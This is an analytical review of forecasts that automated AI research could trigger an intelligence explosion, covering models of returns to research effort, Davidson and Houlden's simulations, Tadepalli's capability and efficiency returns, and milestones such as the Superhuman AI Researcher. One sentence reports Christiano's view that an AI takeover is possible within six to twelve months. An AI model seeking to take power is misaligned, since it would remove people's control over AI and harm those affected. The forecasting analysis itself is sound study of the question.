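# Strategically important AI capability from automated AI research: models, indicators and forecasts

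## The claim, its parts and the terms it needs

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that improves AI: forming research questions, designing and running experiments, writing code and training new models. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some forecasters expect that as AI takes over the rest of this work, progress will speed up so much that capabilities able to shift power between companies or states will arrive within months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a recent paper that sets out this view in full. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, are among its co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper calls the evidence preliminary, but strong enough that governments should prepare.

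### Three propositions

The expectation combines three claims. The automation claim is that AI will do most AI research. The acceleration claim is that this will sharply speed up AI progress. The strategic importance claim is that the resulting capability will change what companies or states can do to one another before others can catch up or adapt. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and the second can be true even if the third is false.

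Progress in AI could slow down even if AI did all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines two separate conditions. "R&D automatability" means that AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI is enough to speed up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. The first condition can hold without the second if further improvements are too hard to find. If doubling the efficiency of AI software takes more than a doubling of all the research effort so far, an AI workforce that grows only as fast as its software improves can't keep up, and progress slows. Forecasters describe this relationship with a parameter called r, the returns to research effort. Shortages of data or of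 computing power for experiments could also slow progress.

Progress could also accelerate without changing the balance of power. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at finding efficient algorithms but the abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy improve no faster, perhaps because there is too little data. Even a broad acceleration might not give anyone a lasting advantage. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, list several reasons: rivals may soon obtain the same capabilities, new technologies still need slow physical experiments and supply chains, and some gains may favour defenders.

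The strategic claim also does not depend on the other two. Human researchers making ordinary progress could produce a system that upsets a military balance, so evidence that a new model is dangerous is not evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up.

These claims are easy to confuse because writers use the same terms for different things. METR (2026) found writers using "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for AI development that needs no people. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also vary. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which can happen only in a mathematical model, while Chan and colleagues define it as years of advances compressed into months or less. A narrower term, "software intelligence explosion", comes from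 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and means a self-sustaining acceleration driven by software progress alone, while the stock of chips and the human staff stay fixed. Software gets this attention because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas getting better chips, or more of them, takes years of manufacturing and construction.

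### From Good's machine to quantitative models

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism. He imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which he expected "an explosive development in science". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the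 twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The missed date does little harm to Good's argument. A larger problem is that the argument doesn't include rates of improvement. Good established that a better designer would exist, but if each improvement is harder to find than the last, successive designers might make smaller and smaller improvements. Cunningham and colleagues single out the word "unquestionably" for this reason.

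Later writers argued about the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI at about the human level to AI far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected it to be sudden. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and with the idea of a "seed AI", a first system able to start the process. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes machines that make themselves smarter, which helps them find further improvements and quickly surpass human intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought this gave too much weight to a single project. In Hanson's view, innovations come in many small pieces from many places, and groups trade and copy them, so one team is unlikely to overtake everybody else. Paul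 Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual because someone will build an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds an excellent one, and the world will already have begun to change by then.

In this debate, "gradual" change can still come soon and do harm. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

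Since 2023, researchers have turned the argument into quantitative models, which replace "sudden" and "gradual" with parameters that can in principle be estimated. Tom Davidson's 2023 model divided AI research and chip development into many tasks and calculated how progress would speed up as AI took over more of them. The research group Epoch AI built a similar model called GATE. Both borrowed from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which had estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, dropped that comparison and extrapolated AI performance on tests instead. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to how much a 1% rise in AI capability raises research output, and how much that in turn raises capability. The product of these responses,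 adjusted for how much harder new ideas become to find, indicates whether the loop sustains itself.

### The inputs to AI progress

Companies developing AI use computing power, or compute, to train the final model (training compute) and to test ideas beforehand (experiment compute). Experiment compute takes the larger share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Companies also use compute to run AI systems that do research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much they spend on this.

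Research labour is the thinking and coding that go into AI research. People supplied nearly all of it until recently, and staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI now supplies a growing part, which creates a feedback loop in which labour and experiment compute together produce software progress, software progress makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the labour.

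Software progress means improvement in algorithms, data and training methods that gets more capability from the same chips. It can be measured by the amount of training needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, that amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. Several are near threefold.

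Effective compute puts hardware and software into a single number:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a company trains a model this year with one unit of training compute and one unit of software efficiency. The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grows as fast and software efficiency triples, next year's model has an effective compute of 3.3 × 3, or about 10. If AI doubles the speed of software progress, efficiency triples twice in the year and effective compute reaches 3.3 × 9, or about 30.

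Overall progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast, because chips supplied half of the original growth and AI did not speed them up. Capability scores tend to rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so a 30-fold increase raises them about 1.5 times as much as a tenfold increase. With the higher estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, the same doubling would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Forecasters therefore need to know how much of past progress came from software to work out what a doubling in the speed of software research does to overall progress.

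The formula has two problems. First, it treats hardware and software as independent, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which software gains were larger at the scale of leading models (2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). If many software gains appear only as training runs grow, past rates overstate what software could do with a fixed stock of chips. Second, "the same capability from less compute" is meaningless without a chosen measure of capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its August 2026 update and now reports results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

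### Three milestones

Forecasts need events to put dates on. The AI Futures Project defines several, and three of them recur throughout the debate.

| Milestone | Informal definition | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's compute, the AI alone matches the output of the company's human coders working without AI |
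| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | The AI passes the AC test and, with 1% of the compute, matches the research judgement of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

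AC and SAR compare AI without people to people without AI. A company could reach both milestones and keep its whole staff, because people and AI together still do better than AI alone. In the group's earlier work, a SAR had to match the best researchers at 30 times the speed and 30 times the number, so a SAR forecast from early 2025 refers to a more demanding milestone than one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

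A SAR has research taste, which an AC may lack. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The distance between the two milestones is disputed. Salvaggio points out that recent training methods reward answers that a computer can check, which explains the rapid gains in coding but does not guarantee gains in judgement. In a study that Salvaggio cites, AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research look more favourable, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. The AI Futures Project used these results in August to revise its estimates. However, P-Zero's tasks had checkable answers, so both findings can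 be right.

TED-AI is the milestone closest to strategic importance, since few contests between states depend on skill at AI research. The model also handles it more loosely than the other milestones. Its developers describe their translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

### The rival picture and the tests of a useful model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known alternative, in which AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. Progress may be fast but is fairly steady, and how fast society adopts AI determines its effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the steps: an invention becomes a product, people and firms choose to use it, and organisations and laws change to accommodate it. Each step relies on lessons from the later ones, so research cannot get far ahead of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,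 Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to self-improving AI and conclude that it would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system.

They also wrote, in 2025, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The spread of automated research since then counts against that judgement, but they had said that their case did not rest on it. They mainly dispute the strategic claim, and measuring an acceleration inside an AI company would not settle that dispute. Their position is harder to defend for uses that need little adoption, such as a cyber operation that one government agency carries out with its own systems.

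Both sides can explain a great deal after the fact, so a model of the loop should have measurable inputs as well as being coherent. Many of these inputs can't yet be measured, at least from outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the largest unknowns: how fast software efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

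A useful model should also predict something that extending the trend line does not. AI has improved quickly for years, so one can forecast much stronger AI next year without assuming a feedback loop. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared simple extrapolations with their full model. The extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028, while one version of the full model, restricted to runs that matched a recent estimate of AI's effect on progress, gave February 2027. These dates are so close that seeing when SAR arrives would do little to show which method is better. A sharper test would be whether progress keeps accelerating as AI does more of the research, while chips and staff grow no faster than before.

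Finally, the conclusions should hold under plausible changes in the assumptions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, more because it had changed its model than because of new evidence. By August 2026 its forecast looked more robust, because three methods of dating AC gave similar answers. The methods were based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. However, the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards the answer they already held.

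## How the loop behaves when AI does all the research

The feedback loop is simplest when AI does every research task inside a company and the number of chips stays fixed. Each software improvement then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which look for the next improvement. Progress accelerates only if this workforce grows fast enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find.

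### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. They divide the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the company's models can generate in a day by the number a model generates in doing a day's research. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That gives a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for tokens per working day could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

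The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. It also assigns all of OpenAI's computing capacity to research, leaving none for customers. Both assumptions are generous, but the conclusion can hold even if they are far off. If expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the central estimate would still be 200,000 researchers. The quality of these researchers matters more than their number. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. The calculation estimates how many expert researchers the chips could support once such an AI exists, but not when it will exist.

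The workforce would also grow quickly. Chan and colleagues expect it to grow a hundredfold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between eight months and two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same gain.

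### The law of motion

To work out whether this growth is fast enough, forecasters use an equation from the economics of innovation, often called the Jones model:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

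The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves each time software efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

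Once AI does all the research, the research workforce grows as the software improves. If a company can run the same AI with half the compute, it can run twice as many copies, so R is proportional to A. The company could instead use an improvement in training to build a more capable AI. Chan and colleagues treat R as proportional to A here too, but they call the assumption potentially questionable, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

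Substituting R = kA, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β), where c = δ · k^λ

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

The equation also implies that each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, β is 1/r and the factor becomes 2^(1/r − 1). The table shows the effect of this factor when the first doubling takes 100 days.

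| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 476 days | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 5 days | 11 months |

If r is 0.8, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. The equation therefore predicts infinite software efficiency after about two and a half years if r is 1.2, and after just under a year if r is 1.9. No real system can reach infinite efficiency, so r must eventually fall, and the equation can describe only part of the path.

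### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

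Many of the figures in the debate come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces to a wider audience. The 2024 paper compares research effort with results in five kinds of software. The best data are for Stockfish, a chess engine, and give an r of 0.825, at which an automated loop would slow down. The 90% interval for computer vision is 0.82 to 2.42. The intervals are wider for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (0.46 to 3.67), and linear programming, a standard optimisation method (0.25 to 3.10). SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, are the only kind whose whole interval is above 1 (1.28 to 6.90).

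Even the chess result is weak evidence that effort caused the progress. The link between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the paper could not correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more programmers.

Eth and Davidson (2025) relied heavily on these estimates to argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then adjust this figure for differences between past computer vision research and a fully automated company.

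| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers stop getting larger hardware, which used to open up easy new gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software advances | 1.2 |

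The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The conclusion that r is above 1 depends on the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, without which the remaining adjustments would take r to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden base the doubling on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

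They also estimate r without converting greater capability into an equivalent number of researchers, and get a value between 1 and 2. However, this second estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed experiment compute and fixed hardware, which cut their main estimate by more than half. The same cut would bring the second estimate below 1. In their simulations, r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% probability that progress accelerates at first.

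Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

They then measured effort for language models differently, using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which makes r slightly less than 1. Using one company's resources instead of paper counts therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

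Each measure leaves out effort that contributed to the result. Modern language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers misses that work. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff misses the academic research they build on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company inputs, so including them would raise r. But *Estimating Idea Production* warns that simply dividing growth rates, as the OpenAI calculation does, overestimates r for chess, probably by a large margin.

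The output data are also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have made that assumption false. Training compute also grew rapidly over the period, so the estimates of r may credit researchers with gains that only larger training runs made possible. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiment compute keeps its two-thirds weight but stops growing, all their estimates fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the same reason.

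Some errors could run the other way. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates omit gains made after the main training run, and that a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. They also point out that existing estimates for AI are based on the compute needed for training, but the number of AI researchers depends more directly on the compute needed to run them, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

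A longer history would not solve every problem with the law of motion. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but a software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so in the equation a sudden, enormous increase in their number produces enormous progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because even an unlimited supply of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

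The estimates are therefore consistent with either an accelerating loop or a fading one. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to narrow the range, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### How much progress, and how fast

If r is below 1, progress slows after full automation, but the arrival of a huge AI workforce could first speed it up far beyond today's pace. Davidson and Houlden simulate both effects. They start with an AI system that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, while compute stays constant. The outcome depends mainly on the initial speed-up, r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

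Davidson and Houlden let the initial speed-up in software progress vary from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8. The median is far below 900 because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and have to share the compute for experiments. A simple economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up. In a survey of five AI researchers, direct answers about overall progress imply a 10-fold speed-up in software, while answers about separate sources of improvement imply 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a median below all three estimates partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements.

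The limits of software are even less certain. Using human learning as a reference point, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

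Davidson and Houlden expect software to become four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than humans. People get little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research, and cannot copy what others have learned. AI need not share these constraints. Adding the gains up to human efficiency gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is slightly less than three orders of magnitude, so even the low end of the range is about twice as many orders of magnitude as the gain observed so far. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that much of their estimate is guesswork.

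In their simulations, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. With their median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, a roughly hundredfold gain in efficiency. After that, progress slows. They acknowledge that this pattern could be wrong in either direction, since r might fall sharply while software is still far from the limit or stay high until software is close to it.

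The results are measured in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent progress and chips for the other half, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress at its usual rate. The fourth column below uses this conversion to give the probability, within their range, that the initial speed-up is large enough without any later acceleration from the feedback loop.

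| Overall progress | Time taken | Software pace needed | Initial speed-up is enough | Probability in the full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 6 times the recent pace | 60% | 57% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

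The best-known result is a probability of nearly 60% that three years of progress happen in one. The initial speed-up alone would give about the same figure. Acceleration raises total progress in some simulations, and slowing lowers it in others. The forecast therefore depends less on the disputed value of r than on how much 900 times the research labour would achieve with the same chips. The evidence on this is a handful of researchers' guesses and some simple calculations.

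The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes. It roughly doubles the probability of three years of progress in four months, and ten years of progress in four months cannot happen without it. Changes to the model also affect the larger jumps more. When Davidson and Houlden let AI's contribution build up gradually before full automation, and raised r and the distance to the limits to suit the earlier start, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, while the probability of three years of progress in one year barely changed. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to at most one significant figure.

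Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation that assumes no initial jump and no limit to how far software can improve. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as in recent years, progress reaches ten times today's rate after about 17 months.

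Leaving out the initial jump makes this calculation cautious, but holding r constant has the opposite effect. For the pace to rise tenfold, software must become about 370 times as efficient. If the limit were 11 orders of magnitude away and r fell as it does in Davidson and Houlden's model, that gain would reduce r from 1.4 to less than 1.1, and most of the acceleration would be over before the pace had risen tenfold.

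The 17-month figure also depends on the unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so the extra researchers would have to make the others more productive instead of duplicating their work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for any particular value. With λ at 0.6 and r unchanged, the same tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

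## When AI does only part of the research

People still do some of the research at the leading AI companies, so the equations for full automation do not yet apply. As long as some tasks need people, those tasks limit the pace of research, and speeding up the automated tasks helps less and less.

Suppose a research project takes ten days of coding and ten days of judgement, which here means choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI can do the coding but not the judgement. If AI codes ten times as fast as a person, the project takes 11 days instead of 20, which is 1.8 times as fast. If AI codes a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.1 days. Even if coding took no time, the judgement would still take ten days, so the project can be at most twice as fast. If AI can also do half of the judgement, the limit rises to four times as fast.

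The equation for full automation cannot represent this limit, because it adds all research labour together. An AI that writes as much code as a thousand people therefore counts as a thousand researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

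Economists call the drag from slow tasks the Baumol effect. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to whole economies and emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli applies their approach to AI research but finds that progress can keep accelerating without full automation, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks fast enough.

How much human tasks limit research output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. In the example, every project needs coding and judgement in equal amounts, so σ is 0. In practice, a researcher who can produce code easily might test ten crude ideas instead of thinking hard about one, so extra coding can replace some judgement. If σ is between 0 and 1, one kind of work can partly replace the other, but the scarcer kind still limits output.

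### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli separates two ways better AI speeds up research. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is the output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The human staff, L, and the compute for running AI researchers, Z, stay fixed. The supply of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers, is X = νZ.

Both quantities depend on the level of AI technology, A, which improves according to the same law of motion as before:

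share of tasks left to people: 1 − α = A^(−μ)

efficiency: ν = c · A^η

Doubling A halves the share of tasks left to people if μ is 1, and doubles the supply of AI labour if η is 1.

However the company divides up the work, its research output R cannot exceed either of two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first ceiling is the total supply of labour. The second is what the staff could achieve if AI labour were unlimited and everyone worked on the tasks that AI cannot do. When people must do half the tasks and σ is 0, the second ceiling is 2L, the same doubling as in the coding example. When σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, it is 5.9L.

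The table uses Tadepalli's formula with that σ to show research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| AI labour relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 958 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff increases output by only about a third. When AI labour is 10 times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing.

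For progress to keep accelerating, both ceilings must rise fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run the labour ceiling grows in proportion to A^η and the human-task ceiling in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β, which gives two conditions:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour doubles r_E times (the efficiency returns) and the human-task ceiling doubles r_C times (the capability returns). If η is 1, r_E is the same as r under full automation, so Tadepalli in effect keeps the old condition and adds another.

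Progress eventually depends on the smaller of the two returns. If only r_E is above 1, AI labour multiplies but people cannot keep up with their remaining tasks, and research runs into the human-task ceiling. If only r_C is above 1, AI can do nearly everything, but the same chips have to cover more and more tasks because learning a new task does not add AI workers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add workers when the number of chips is fixed.

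These conditions apply to the long run. Progress can speed up for a while even if one of the returns is below 1, for example while a company hands its easiest tasks to AI. If both returns are above 1, A again reaches infinity in finite time, even though people always keep some of the tasks.

Tadepalli uses "capability" more narrowly than usual. If a model gets better at a task it could already do, Tadepalli counts this as an efficiency gain, treating one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones. Tadepalli therefore still makes the assumption about students and Alec Radford within each task, but considers it easier to accept there than for research as a whole.

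### From time horizons to a rate of automation

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates, as others have done for r. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures gives an r_E of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a list showing which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

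Since 2023 the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. Larger training runs produced part of this growth, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. On that estimate, the horizon would have grown about 2.4-fold a year if training compute had stayed fixed.

To estimate what share of tasks AI can do as its horizon grows, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli also assumes that working hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). The 96 suitable tasks in METR's test suite with measured human completion times give a k of 1.31. Each time the horizon doubles, AI therefore takes over about 60% of the work that people still do.

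At the software-driven rate, the share left to people shrinks by about 69% a year. Adjusting for σ and dividing by the growth of research effort gives an r_C of 3.45.

This estimate extrapolates a long way from few data. Tadepalli fits the distribution to tasks that take longer than four hours. Only 15 of the 96 tasks do, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. Tadepalli therefore assumes that projects lasting weeks follow the same pattern as tasks lasting hours. METR also acknowledges that its tasks have a clearer scope and need less outside context than real work. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 lowers r_C to about 1.3, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5.

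The efficiency estimate is better founded but much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli combines four measurements:

| What was measured | Efficiency growth per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Compute needed for a fixed performance in image classification | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
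| Language-model gains that do not depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |

The GPQA measurement is the only one of the four that concerns the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. Used alone, it would raise r_E to about 1.4, but it comes from the prices of a few open-weight models over a short period. If research effort includes experiment compute as well as staff, effort has grown faster and r_E falls to 0.8. Reasonable choices can therefore put r_E above or below 1.

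Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37% of the simulations, only capability improves fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency does. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research.

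Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs exactly. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

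The largest omission from Tadepalli's model is experiment compute. In the model, compute only runs AI researchers, so they never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the work as a theory of AI labour. The model also leaves out any limit from training compute. Adding either constraint would make an explosion less likely.

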